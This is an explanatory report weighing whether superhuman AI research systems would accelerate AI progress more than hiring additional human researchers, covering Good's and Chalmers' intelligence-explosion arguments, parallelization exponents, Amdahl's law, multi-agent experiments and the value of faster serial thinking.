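# Would a superhuman AI designer speed up AI research much more than additional human researchers?

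## The question and the quantities it turns on

AI research is the work of making AI systems more capable, and AI systems now do part of it. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from the AI company Anthropic, describes a lab that delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. An AI system that does AI research is an AI designer, and it is superhuman when it does the research better than the best human researchers. For some sixty years, people have expected that such a machine would improve AI faster than humans can, and that its improved successors would go faster still. A more modest expectation is that it would add about as much as several thousand more human researchers. The two expectations rest on different views of how research effort produces progress, and most of the disagreement is about a few quantities.

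### Good's argument and its hidden premise

The argument for expecting a much larger speedup goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he declined to guess at the principles they would use.

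It follows easily that the machine designs something better than itself, but not how much better or how soon. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wrote the argument as an induction, which shows where it needs a further assumption. The first machine more intelligent than its makers exceeds them by some margin δ. It builds a successor, which builds another, and so on. The chain can reach any level of intelligence if each machine can exceed its own maker by at least δ. This requires that a gain in intelligence always bring a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this assumption the proportionality thesis and described it as the most crucial one in the argument.

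He also listed ways in which it might fail. Intelligence may have a ceiling, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or the returns may shrink. For example, a 10% gain may lead to a 5% gain in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. Even if that pattern continued forever, the total gain would level off at about 21%, which is too small to be an explosion.

Chalmers gave little evidence for the thesis. He pointed to Alan Turing, whose advantage over an average person in design ability was, he supposed, fairly small, yet made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replied that this example comes from a single moment in the earliest days of computing, before the easy discoveries had been made. A sceptic can accept that the thesis held then but deny that it would keep holding through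 a long run of self-improvement. Thorstad also objected that Chalmers had moved from intelligence to design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was and designed nothing comparable. The first objection seems right. The second weakens the argument less, because Chalmers restated the argument for any capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and an AI designer is by definition good at AI research.

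A further gap, more important for this question, is that the proportionality thesis concerns what a designer can build but not how quickly. A designer that needed thirty years of experiments to build a far better system would still satisfy the thesis. Chalmers reached "soon after" only by adding the premise that the machines would run on hardware much faster than our own.

### Why a larger staff might do as much

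Even if the superhuman designer exists and is as talented as supposed, a sceptic can still expect it to contribute little that a lab could not get by hiring more researchers.

Progress in AI depends on experiments. Nobody knows whether a new method works until someone trains a model with it, and the training takes the same chips and the same weeks whoever had the idea. Progress also depends on new ideas, and good ones get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. People catch the easy fish first, and the ones that remain are harder to catch. He insists that this is "a feature of problems, not agents", so a more intelligent researcher would still face the harder problems that remain. Some work also can't be divided among more researchers, because one step needs the result of the step before. Thorstad uses a calculation from the economist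 Philippe Aghion and colleagues to show how much the part that doesn't speed up can limit the whole process. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and one-tenth does not speed up at all, the whole runs only ten times faster.

Together, these arguments make a serious case that a superhuman designer would not speed up AI research much more than additional human researchers would. It would face the same wait for chips, the same scarcity of ideas, and the same slow steps in research.

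But they affect the comparison with hired humans in different ways. Waiting for experiments makes the two cases more alike, because if every project is idle until chips come free, it hardly matters whether humans or AIs are waiting. Scarce ideas slow both the larger staff and the AI designers, but the workforce that gets through more research will still be further along at the end of the year. Indivisible work may even favour the AI, because adding a tenth person does not speed up a chain of steps that must be done in order, whereas a worker who takes each step ten times as fast speeds it up a good deal.

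Thorstad is also arguing against a larger claim than the one at issue here, namely that machine intelligence will undergo a sustained, accelerating rise over several orders of magnitude. He allows that falling research productivity may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. The question of whether AI designers would outdo a larger human staff over the next few years concerns that nearer range, so a reader could fully accept his case against an intelligence explosion and still answer yes.

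### What AI research consists of

How much a better designer helps depends on which parts of the work it affects. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, which a computer adjusts over weeks or months, in what researchers call a training run, until the model predicts or answers well. Before the final run that produces the finished model, researchers think of a change, perhaps to the layout of the network or to the rule that adjusts the numbers, and write the code for it. They then run experiments, mostly smaller training runs with and without the change, and decide from the results whether the gain is real and whether it will hold in a much larger model.

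Data is the remaining ingredient. Staff filter the text a model learns from, commission examples of good work for later stages of training, and build practice tasks that a program can mark automatically.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, mostly economists, sort these ingredients by what they produce. Research labour (the thinking and engineering, by people or by AI) and experiment compute (the computing power used to test ideas) produce better methods. Those methods, together with data and the computing power for the final training run, produce a more capable model. By one estimate the paper cites, experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs took the rest. Another estimate in the paper puts researchers' salaries at around a third of the cost of training a model. An AI designer replaces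 or multiplies the research labour but doesn't change the supply of chips.

AI research also involves different kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little time or compute. A change meant to make a finished model run faster can be tested by timing the model, whereas a new architecture may need a large training run before anyone knows how good it is. Work that is easy to check does not always have much room for improvement, though. If low-level code already uses half of what a chip can deliver, no designer can more than double its efficiency. So a system might be superhuman at one part of AI research and still add little to the whole.

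AI also improves without better research, because companies keep buying more chips. Algorithmic progress is the improvement that comes from better methods. Cunningham and colleagues measure it by the computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If that halves, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Their simple illustration is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model as capable as GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year. Other estimates in their survey range from 1.5 times a year in small models to about 3 times a year for the first and longest phase of training. The highest estimate for all phases together is 10 times a year. The computing power used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

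To a first approximation, gains from better methods and more computing power multiply. Methods that are 3 times as efficient, run on 4 times the computing power, achieve what the old methods would have achieved with 12 times the computing power. The rule is inexact because some methods help only in very large models, so part of the apparent gain from better methods depends on having more chips. Estimating the effect of AI designers still requires separating the two, because a lab that triples its chips in the year it starts using AI designers will progress quickly, and the designers may account for little of that progress.

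The quantity to estimate is the research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI progress runs than it would with today's human staff and the same computing power. If a lab's current staff would triple the efficiency of its methods in a year, the same gain would take three months with a speed-up of 4.

### Number, speed and judgement

AI designers can differ from added human researchers in three ways. There can be more of them, because copying a program costs only the chips needed to run it, while a person takes decades to raise and educate. Each can have a higher serial speed, meaning that it thinks and works faster. Each can also have better research judgement, which is the skill of choosing questions and experiments and interpreting the results. People in the field often call this "research taste".

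Chalmers treated an explosion of speed and an explosion of intelligence as logically independent, and noted that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, had discussed in 1985 what would follow from a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers. Recent definitions tend to combine speed, intelligence and numbers, but the combinations differ considerably, as shown by the terms since Good that Cunningham (2026) collected in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In a 2025 forecast by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, full automation means that each human researcher is replaced by 30 AI systems, each as capable as that person and thinking 30 times as fast. This gives 900 times as much thinking of the same quality. The AI Futures Model, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, uses the same number and speed but requires the systems to match the best human researcher. Kokotajlo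 and others had earlier defined a "superintelligent AI researcher" as one vastly better than the best humans, which emphasises judgement.

Two forecasters who both discuss automating AI research may therefore be describing very different workforces. Hiring more people can compete with an AI designer only on the number of researchers, so an argument for the AI designer that rests on number alone is an argument for a large, cheap staff. Any advantage specific to the AI has to come mainly from its speed and judgement.

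### A single gain or a compounding one

A speed-up can also happen once or lead to further speed-ups. Suppose AI designers immediately raise a lab's speed-up from 1 to 4. If it stays at 4, the lab makes as much progress each year as it used to make in four. If the better models that result are also better researchers, they may raise it to 5, then to 7, and so on.

Chalmers quotes an old illustration by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, who has since dropped the estimate it supported. In the illustration, computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers. Once the designers are themselves computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings occur within four years. This result depends on the assumption that each doubling takes the same amount of work. If each one required twice as much work as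 the last, the doublings would keep arriving every two years, and if the work increased faster than that, they would come more and more slowly. By 2013 Yudkowsky had recast Good's argument in these terms, as a question about the growth that comes from reinvesting intelligence in making more of it.

Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps getting faster because of AI itself, with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case, in which capability goes to infinity in finite time. In their models, neither necessarily follows from Good's premises, even when machines do all the research.

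The usual phrase for this subject, "recursive self-improvement", blurs these distinctions. In a note published by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's contributors distinguish several uses. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the phrase to any feedback in which a model's abilities help make better models. Anthropic's report reserves it for full autonomy, meaning an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and adds "We are not there yet". Others mean runaway growth. Jack Clark, a co-author of that report, has used the phrase in both a "maximalist" sense, for the autonomous successor, and a "prosaic" sense, for a compounding rise in the productivity of AI labs. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that the field's technical vocabulary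 ("self-refine", "self-play" and so on) also conflates fundamentally different ambitions.

"Recursive self-improvement" has several meanings, and what one describes can happen without the others. Feedback of the loosest sort is as old as technology, and people who design chips on computers already have it. Full autonomy need not be fast. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, uses the term "adequacy" for the stage at which machines can just barely keep a sector going without people, "painstakingly limping along". Progress could also speed up severalfold while humans still chose every research direction. So readers learn very little from a claim that recursive self-improvement has begun, or is impossible, until the speaker says which meaning they intend.

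### An example lab

The estimate uses the example of a lab with 1,000 researchers and a fixed amount of computing power for experiments and training. The lab can either hire until it has 10,000 researchers or run 10,000 AI designers that work 10 times as fast as a person and may also have better judgment. The example does not count the chips needed to run the designers.

The hired staff supply 10 times as many hours of research labour as today's lab, and the AI designers supply 100 times as many. If progress were proportional to hours, hiring would give a research speed-up of 10 and the AI designers one of 100, before accounting for differences in judgement. If every project instead had to wait for chips, the two speed-ups might be nearly equal, both only slightly above 1.

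The speed-up from the hired staff is the added-humans baseline, and the speed-up from the AI designers means little without it. If the AI designers gave a speed-up of 8 over today's lab and hiring alone would have given 7, the AI designers would have added almost nothing beyond what hiring could.

The estimate therefore starts with how much the 10,000 people would really add. The next steps make the same number of workers ten times faster and then give them better judgement. Limited computing power and slow experiments then reduce some of the gain. It is worth asking whether the speed-up grows as better AI improves AI, or fades as ideas run short, only after accounting for those limits. Measurements from inside AI companies then help check the separate factors before they are combined into a figure for the lab.

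## How much more research a larger staff does

If the example lab hires until it has 10,000 researchers, it gets ten times as many hours of work, but its research does not go ten times as fast. Some of the new people repeat work others have done, some of their time goes into keeping each other informed, and some tasks can't start until other tasks are finished.

### Why ten times the people do less than ten times the research

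A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods, because it can repeat everything it already does. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) explains why doubling the inputs to research doesn't guarantee twice the output. It is by Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. If two teams discover the same algorithm, the lab has gained only one algorithm. Such repeats probably become more common as the staff grows, since everyone reads the same papers and works on the same models. The second discovery has some value as a check on the first, but much less than a new idea.

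A larger staff also spends more time coordinating. In 1975 the software engineer Fred Brooks warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Takuya Oikawa (2026), in *マルチエージェントは「チーム」になれるのか* ("Can multi-agent systems become a team?"), uses Brooks's reasons to explain the trouble that companies now have with groups of AI agents. The lab's 1,000 researchers form about half a million pairs who might need to talk. Ten times the staff would form about a hundred times as many pairs, or 50 million. A lab can avoid most of those conversations by splitting into teams, but then one team may repeat work because it hasn't heard what another has found. New people also need training, which takes time from the colleagues who know the work best.

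Some steps in research also have to happen in order, which limits how much a larger staff can speed it up. Trammell gives the example of trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could double the factory's output in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds.

Thorstad's example, in which one slow tenth of a process limits the speed of the whole, illustrates Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies the law to science. If a fraction f of the work goes S times as fast and the rest goes at its old pace, the whole goes 1/(1 − f + f/S) times as fast. The same formula works for a larger staff if f is the fraction of the work that can be divided among people. If two-thirds of the example lab's work divides perfectly among ten times as many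 people and one-third does not divide at all, the lab works 2.5 times as fast.

The next 9,000 researchers are also likely to be weaker than the first 1,000, because a lab hires the best people it can attract first.

### The parallelization exponent

Economists usually compress all these losses into one number. They write

output = N^λ

where N is the number of researchers as a multiple of today's staff, and λ (lambda) is the parallelization exponent. If λ is 1, output grows in proportion to the staff, and if it is 0, extra people add nothing. In between, each doubling of the staff multiplies output by 2^λ, which is about 1.3 when λ is 0.4 and 1.6 when λ is 0.7.

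For the example lab, N is 10. The larger staff does 10^0.4 = 2.5 times as much research if λ is 0.4, and 10^0.7 = 5.0 times as much if λ is 0.7. So the added-humans baseline is a research speed-up of between 2.5 and 5, if these two values are about right. To reach a speed-up of 10 by hiring alone, the lab would need about 27,000 researchers if λ is 0.7 and about 316,000 if it is 0.4. Each of the last few people it hires on the way to 10,000 contributes about a third as much as an average researcher does today if λ is 0.7, and about a tenth as much if it is 0.4.

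The exponent λ is a penalty for doing research at the same time, not for doing a lot of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a model in which technology depends on research effort raised to the power λ and then added up over the years. A thousand people working for ten years put in as many hours as 10,000 people working for one year. But if 1,000 people supply one unit of useful research a year, the first group supplies ten units in this model and the second supplies only 2.5 or 5, depending on λ. The smaller group can learn from each year's results before starting the next year's work.

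The values 0.4 and 0.7 are illustrations, and the published figures are not much more certain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 3/4, which would give the lab a speed-up of 5.6, but it models technology in general over decades. In its model, the growth rate of technology depends on S^λ × A^−β, where S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. It sets β at 2.4 and assumes research effort has grown by about 4% a year.

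A history of steady growth can determine the ratio of λ to β but leaves λ itself almost undetermined. For technology to grow at a steady rate, the gain from more researchers has to cancel the rising difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of research effort must equal β times the growth rate of technology. If research effort grows at 4% a year, technology grows at 1.25% a year when λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, and also when λ = 0.4 and β = 1.28. To estimate λ and β separately, an economist would need cases in which the number of researchers changed sharply and little else did.

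Other models use widely different values of λ. Ramez Naam, a futurist who doubts that AI will soon improve itself explosively, compared two of them in October 2026. In an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, so λ is 1. In a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, so λ is about 1.4. Naam describes both figures as assumptions. If the higher figure is right, the example lab's tenfold hiring would produce a 24-fold speed-up. An exponent above 1 means that each researcher gets more done as others join, which might happen in a small group that lacks some speciality but is hard to believe in a lab that already employs 1,000 people.

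Papers also use λ to mean different things. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), λ is at most 1 and measures the return to expanding research labour and computing power together, so the return to hiring alone, with the same chips, would be lower. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that good estimates of the returns to research effort at the frontier of AI are hard to get. A baseline of 2.5 to 5 is a reasonable guess given the reasons for loss, but the evidence above does not rule out 2 or 7.

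### A ceiling on parallel work

If λ is constant, each doubling of the staff brings the same proportional gain however large the staff already is. This implies, oddly, that a lab can reach any speed by adding enough researchers. With λ = 0.4, the example lab would work 100 times as fast with 100 million researchers. No lab will hire that many people, but forecasts of automated AI research involve millions of artificial researchers, so the assumption that λ is constant matters for those forecasts.

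Trammell thinks it is implausible. His alternative adds a second ingredient, "parallelization technology", meaning whatever helps people or machines divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a production line at once, and the software Anthropic uses to coordinate teams of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a more unusual attempt, in which agents bid virtual money for the chance to act and gradually take on specialised roles. In Trammell's model, useful research effort equals the effort available, up to the amount that current parallelization technology can absorb. Any effort beyond that is wasted until the technology improves.

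The table shows how much research speeds up as the staff grows, both with a constant exponent λ and under Amdahl's law. Amdahl's law puts a ceiling on the speed-up because people can divide only a fixed share of the work.

| Staff, as a multiple of today's | λ = 0.4 | Two-thirds of work divides | λ = 0.7 | Eight-ninths of work divides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 25 | 8.3 |
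| 1,000 | 16 | 3.0 | 126 | 8.9 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 3 | unlimited | 9 |

The ceiling makes a huge difference with a thousand times the staff but none with ten times. A lab that knew only its speed before and after a tenfold expansion therefore could not tell which column it was in. The historical record has the same weakness. Trammell believes that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them. If he is right, the historical evidence comes mostly from below the ceiling, and we can learn little from it about how high the ceiling is.

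Trammell argues that even if AI research is unusually easy to divide, no lab could have enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion adjustable numbers could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, far too many to store, let alone test. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and they need earlier results to choose well. Each experiment also includes calculations that must wait for previous ones. More chips let a lab run more experiments at the same time, but they don't shorten any single experiment.

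This affects forecasts that assume a constant λ. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Eth and Davidson, compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. They find that software has probably improved faster, and infer that progress would speed itself up once AI does the research. In Trammell's model, too, there would be no explosion if software had improved more slowly than research effort grew. But if software has improved faster, whether an explosion follows depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps pace with the growing number of researchers, Eth and Davidson's conclusion holds. If it improves more slowly than the number of researchers grows but faster than technology as a whole, the explosion still happens, but later. If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential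 growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* faces a similar difficulty. It estimates that a fast-growing population of AI researchers could produce about 300 years' worth of technological progress in a decade, using the constant exponent of 3/4. But it also mentions that these researchers might take on the most divisible tasks first, leaving tasks that are harder and harder to divide.

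The robot factory seems enough to establish that some ceiling exists, but where it lies for AI research is unknown. Trammell himself says that the ceiling need not prevent or even delay an explosion. To find the ceiling, he suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same amount of time to do the same well-defined task, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, faster to train. His longer paper on the subject also proposes looking at past improvements to NanoGPT. Different people could have found independent improvements at the same time, but if one improvement helps only when another is present, researchers probably had to find them in sequence.

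The ceiling gives the example lab no reason to prefer people to machines, since both options involve 10,000 workers. It matters more if the lab then wants a million copies. Copies could also have a higher ceiling than people, because a new copy can start with everything the others know. Trammell expects this to bring a large but limited one-time gain.

### Experiments with groups of agents

Naam is more pessimistic than Trammell about AI copies. He agrees that more agents can get through many problems sooner, but he finds that the gains from adding agents shrink very quickly when a problem is too hard for one agent.

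In Naam's comparison, doubling the output takes four times as many agents if the exponent λ is 0.5, 32 times as many if it is 0.2, and 1,024 times as many if it is 0.1. Logarithmic returns are worse than any of these in the long run, because each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount. If the first tenfold increase raised the example lab's speed-up from 1 to 2.5, the next would raise it to 4 and the one after to 5.5, whereas a constant λ of 0.4 would give 6.3 and 16. Naam concludes that the clearest evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic or even flatter returns, but he admits that the data are thinner than he would like and that the returns may change.

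How far this applies to a research lab depends on what the experiments measure. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of solving a certain problem, independently of the others. With ten agents, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, and with a hundred, success is almost certain. Another 900 would add almost nothing on that problem, but a lab would give them other problems to work on. So a score that levels off near 100% is weak evidence about how much research a large group could do. A score that levels off at 50% is more discouraging, because it suggests that no copy can solve half the problems and that adding copies won't help.

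Naam's argument is therefore strongest when progress requires new concepts that no copy can come up with, and weaker when research consists of many modest improvements. He accepts that parallel agents can help automate a search through an AI system's possible settings. The disagreement is largely about how much AI progress comes from that kind of search and how much comes from breakthroughs.

In controlled experiments, the benefit of adding AI agents depended strongly on the task. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* describes 180 experiments with three families of models and five ways of arranging the agents. The researchers kept the instructions, tools and total amount of text constant. On financial analysis, where separate agents could study sales, costs and market data, a group with a central coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent.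 On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent, because each action changed the materials available for the next. Groups mostly stopped being worthwhile once a single agent could solve about 45% of a task. When agents did not share information, errors built up to 17 times faster than with a single agent, and a central coordinator cut that to about four times.

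Researchers at Stanford tested four models on two tests of multi-step reasoning, comparing a single agent with five team designs. With equal computing power, the single agent was almost always at least as good, according to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*. The researchers attribute this to information getting lost each time one agent passes work to another. Teams did better when the researchers badly corrupted the text the agents had to read, and teams helped weaker models more than strong ones.

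A third experiment, by the research company NTT and Harvard, increased the number of agents directly. Each agent saw part of a national flag, and the group had to agree on the country. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* ("Can there be too many AI agents?") says that a game ended when at least 85% of the agents agreed for three rounds in a row or when it reached its step limit. Groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence between them, while larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed each other's guesses.

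None of these experiments measures λ for AI research. The Google and Stanford teams divided a fixed budget among more agents, which is like splitting one person's working week among ten people, whereas a lab that hires or runs more copies gets more hours of work. The flag game does add workers, but it requires nearly all of them to agree, while a research lab can pursue several ideas at once without agreement. The experiments do support the point about waiting. More workers help when the work splits into separate pieces, but they can make the results worse when each step changes the next.

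The agents in such studies may also be poor guides to later ones. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, says the company now sometimes trains its models together, gives them tools to message each other, and rewards them for meeting shared objectives. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* suggests that large groups may become a new way of turning computing power into better results, "at least up to a point". In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, a writer who teaches managers had expected people to have to design organisations for agents, but now thinks the agents can learn to organise themselves. In Trammell's terms, parallelization technology is improving, but it is unclear by how much.

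### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The most striking case for a large staff comes from mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had settled a question about the equations that describe fluid flow. The proof shows that smooth motion in three dimensions can break down in finite time, with the speed growing without limit. About 10,000 agents worked at once for 88 hours. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (word fragments), according to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

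The proof is probably correct. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, spent a further 17 hours helping to translate it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Scientific American writes that this check "all but guarantees its correctness", and Quanta Magazine writes that it gives mathematicians confidence, though more scrutiny was to follow. A person still has to confirm that the statement at the top of the file is the problem mathematicians meant, because Lean can't check that. According to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*, official recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

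Even if the proof is correct, it is little evidence of how much using many agents helped. Together, the agents did about 100 years of continuous work. A single agent would have needed all 100 years if λ were 1, a little over six years if λ were 0.7, and about five months if λ were 0.4. The announcement is compatible with any of these, and also with a single agent never finding the proof, however long it worked.

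The model's ability is the other unknown. OpenAI called it "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", as Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports, and the company spent millions of dollars on the run. To separate the effect of the number of agents from that of the model's ability, someone would have to give the problem to 100 and to 1,000 copies of the same model, and then to 10,000 copies of a weaker one. The closest comparison is an earlier stage of the project, in which nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on a related question about the Euler equations, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. But that problem was different and somewhat easier, so comparing the two runs doesn't show the effect of adding agents.

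Two months later, mathematicians announced results they had reached with a different division of work. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Independent mathematicians ran several Lean checkers on the proof and reported that every step was valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*, Alpöge chose the approach and Claude then supplied key steps. Just as many copies of Claude may have been running at once, so this doesn't prove that a small number is enough,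 but it does suggest that the choice of direction can matter a great deal, however many workers there are.

In the OpenAI run, ten thousand copies worked on a single hard problem without their arguments and messages disrupting the work, so the limit of 16 in the flag game does not hold in general. But mathematics suits such a group unusually well, because agents can check a step by reasoning alone, while AI researchers often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works.

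### Copies of one excellent researcher

So far this report has assumed roughly the same exponent for 10,000 copies as for 10,000 people. There are reasons to think copies would do better than people, or worse.

The clearest advantage of an AI designer is quality. A lab that keeps hiring has to take weaker candidates, whereas every copy of an AI designer has the same ability. Suppose the 9,000 new people are on average half as productive as the 1,000 already there. Adjusted for quality, the larger staff then supplies 5.5 times today's labour rather than 10 times. If it still gives a speed-up of 5.0, the losses from duplication, coordination and waiting must be small, and 10,000 workers as good as today's would give a speed-up of about 8.8. If the larger staff gives a speed-up of 2.5, 10,000 such workers would give about 3.5. Avoiding weaker hires might therefore raise the speed-up by a factor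 of 1.4 to 1.8, though the assumption that new hires are half as productive is only a guess.

Copies may also be easier to coordinate. Trammell notes that they can start with the same knowledge and share code and records of experiments without years of training, and that they presumably won't leave to found a competitor. *we are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also claims that any additional training can apply to all the copies and that each can understand what another writes. A commenter disputed both points. The commenter argued that training a model for one task slightly harms its performance on others, so a lab probably couldn't merge a million separately trained copies into one model with all their skills. The commenter also sometimes can't follow their own code the morning after writing it, so copies of the same mind might not understand each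 other's work.

Checking each other's work also takes time. Oikawa cites a study of more than 10,000 developers by the company Faros AI, which found that teams that used AI heavily completed 98% more code changes but spent 91% more time reviewing them. People did much of that reviewing, and AI designers could take over more of it. But copies of the same designer would review each other's work well only if they noticed mistakes that the other copies missed.

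Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell remarks that Einstein and Bohr together may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* reports that in the NTT and Harvard research, teams that combined different models did better than teams of a single model. When a group pools its opinions and the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ, even an unlimited number of members is no more accurate, on average, than 1/ρ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, ten thousand copies voting on which research direction to pursue are about as accurate as ten independent advisers. Human researchers share opinions too, since they have attended the same universities and conferences, but Trammell judges that today's copies are much less diverse than a human team of the same size.

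Defenders of cloning reply that a good researcher can learn a new field and change approach, so copies need not stay alike. A lab could give them different training, reading or assignments. Trammell expects that AI teams could eventually be more varied than human ones, because engineers can alter an artificial network far more than anyone can alter a brain. That is plausible, but somebody would still have to do the work of making the copies different.

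The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Shared blind spots do the most harm when the group has to decide what to try or notice that an accepted idea is wrong. They do much less harm when the group has 10,000 separate pieces of code to write and test, because that work mainly requires every worker to be good. Copies should do better than hired staff at that kind of work. To choose research directions, the lab would do well to keep its 1,000 human researchers and run more than one model. 10,000 copies working at human speed with ordinary judgement would probably give the lab somewhat more than the factor of 2.5 to 5 it could get by hiring, but not several times more.

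## How much it helps to think faster

Ten thousand copies working at human pace do roughly the work of 10,000 very good employees. The AI designers in the example lab also work ten times as fast. Making researchers faster avoids most of the losses that come from adding more of them, because working faster doesn't duplicate anyone's work or create more colleagues to keep informed. Each step of a project can also start sooner because the one before it finishes sooner.

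### Speed against numbers

If s is serial speed as a multiple of a person's, the lab's output of research labour is

output = s × N^λ

Ten times the staff working at ten times the speed multiplies effective research labour by 10 × 2.5 = 25 if the parallelization exponent λ is 0.4, and by 10 × 5.0 = 50 if it is 0.7. Hiring ten times the staff at normal speed multiplies it by only 2.5 or 5, respectively. These figures don't account for the time researchers spend waiting for experiments.

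If the lab got the same number of hours from 100,000 people instead, its output would be 6.3 times today's if λ is 0.4 and 25 times if it is 0.7. The same hours therefore produce two to four times as much when they come from faster thinking. To match the AI designers by hiring, the lab would need about 3.2 million researchers if λ is 0.4 and 270,000 if it is 0.7. If adding people could raise output to at most, say, nine times today's, no amount of hiring would match the AI designers.

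This bears on a common argument for modest expectations. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) divides science into routine work, perhaps 90% of the labour, and a chain of new insights, each of which depends on earlier ones. Adding agents can't compress the chain, so by Amdahl's law science could go only about ten times as fast. That is right about adding agents. But the limit of ten assumes that the insights keep arriving at the human pace. If AI designers also have the insights, and reach each one ten times sooner, the chain takes a tenth as long and the limit rises to 100. The paper attributes the limit to the logical structure of discovery, but logic fixes only the order of the steps, and says nothing about how long each one takes. (Whether AI designers would have the insights at all is a matter of judgement, not speed.)

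### Three imaginary companies

The fullest case for speed is *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, written with help from Eli Lifland. It compares three companies that have very different workforces but the same total computing power, measured in H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
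|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a leading AI company | A leading AI company after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp stands for a leading AI company a few years from now, and AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over its research. Both have 10 million chips for one year, but AutomatedCorp's researchers think 50 times as fast, so they do 50 years of work in that year. Each of those 50 years of work gets only a fiftieth of the computing power, so the table lists 200,000 chips for AutomatedCorp.

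Greenblatt includes SlowCorp to test the reader's intuitions. In its one week, SlowCorp can do as much computing as NormalCorp does in a year. He thinks it would still make much less progress than NormalCorp makes in that year, because 800 middling people with a week to think could not make good use of so many chips. He guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, about five weeks, to match SlowCorp's total progress.

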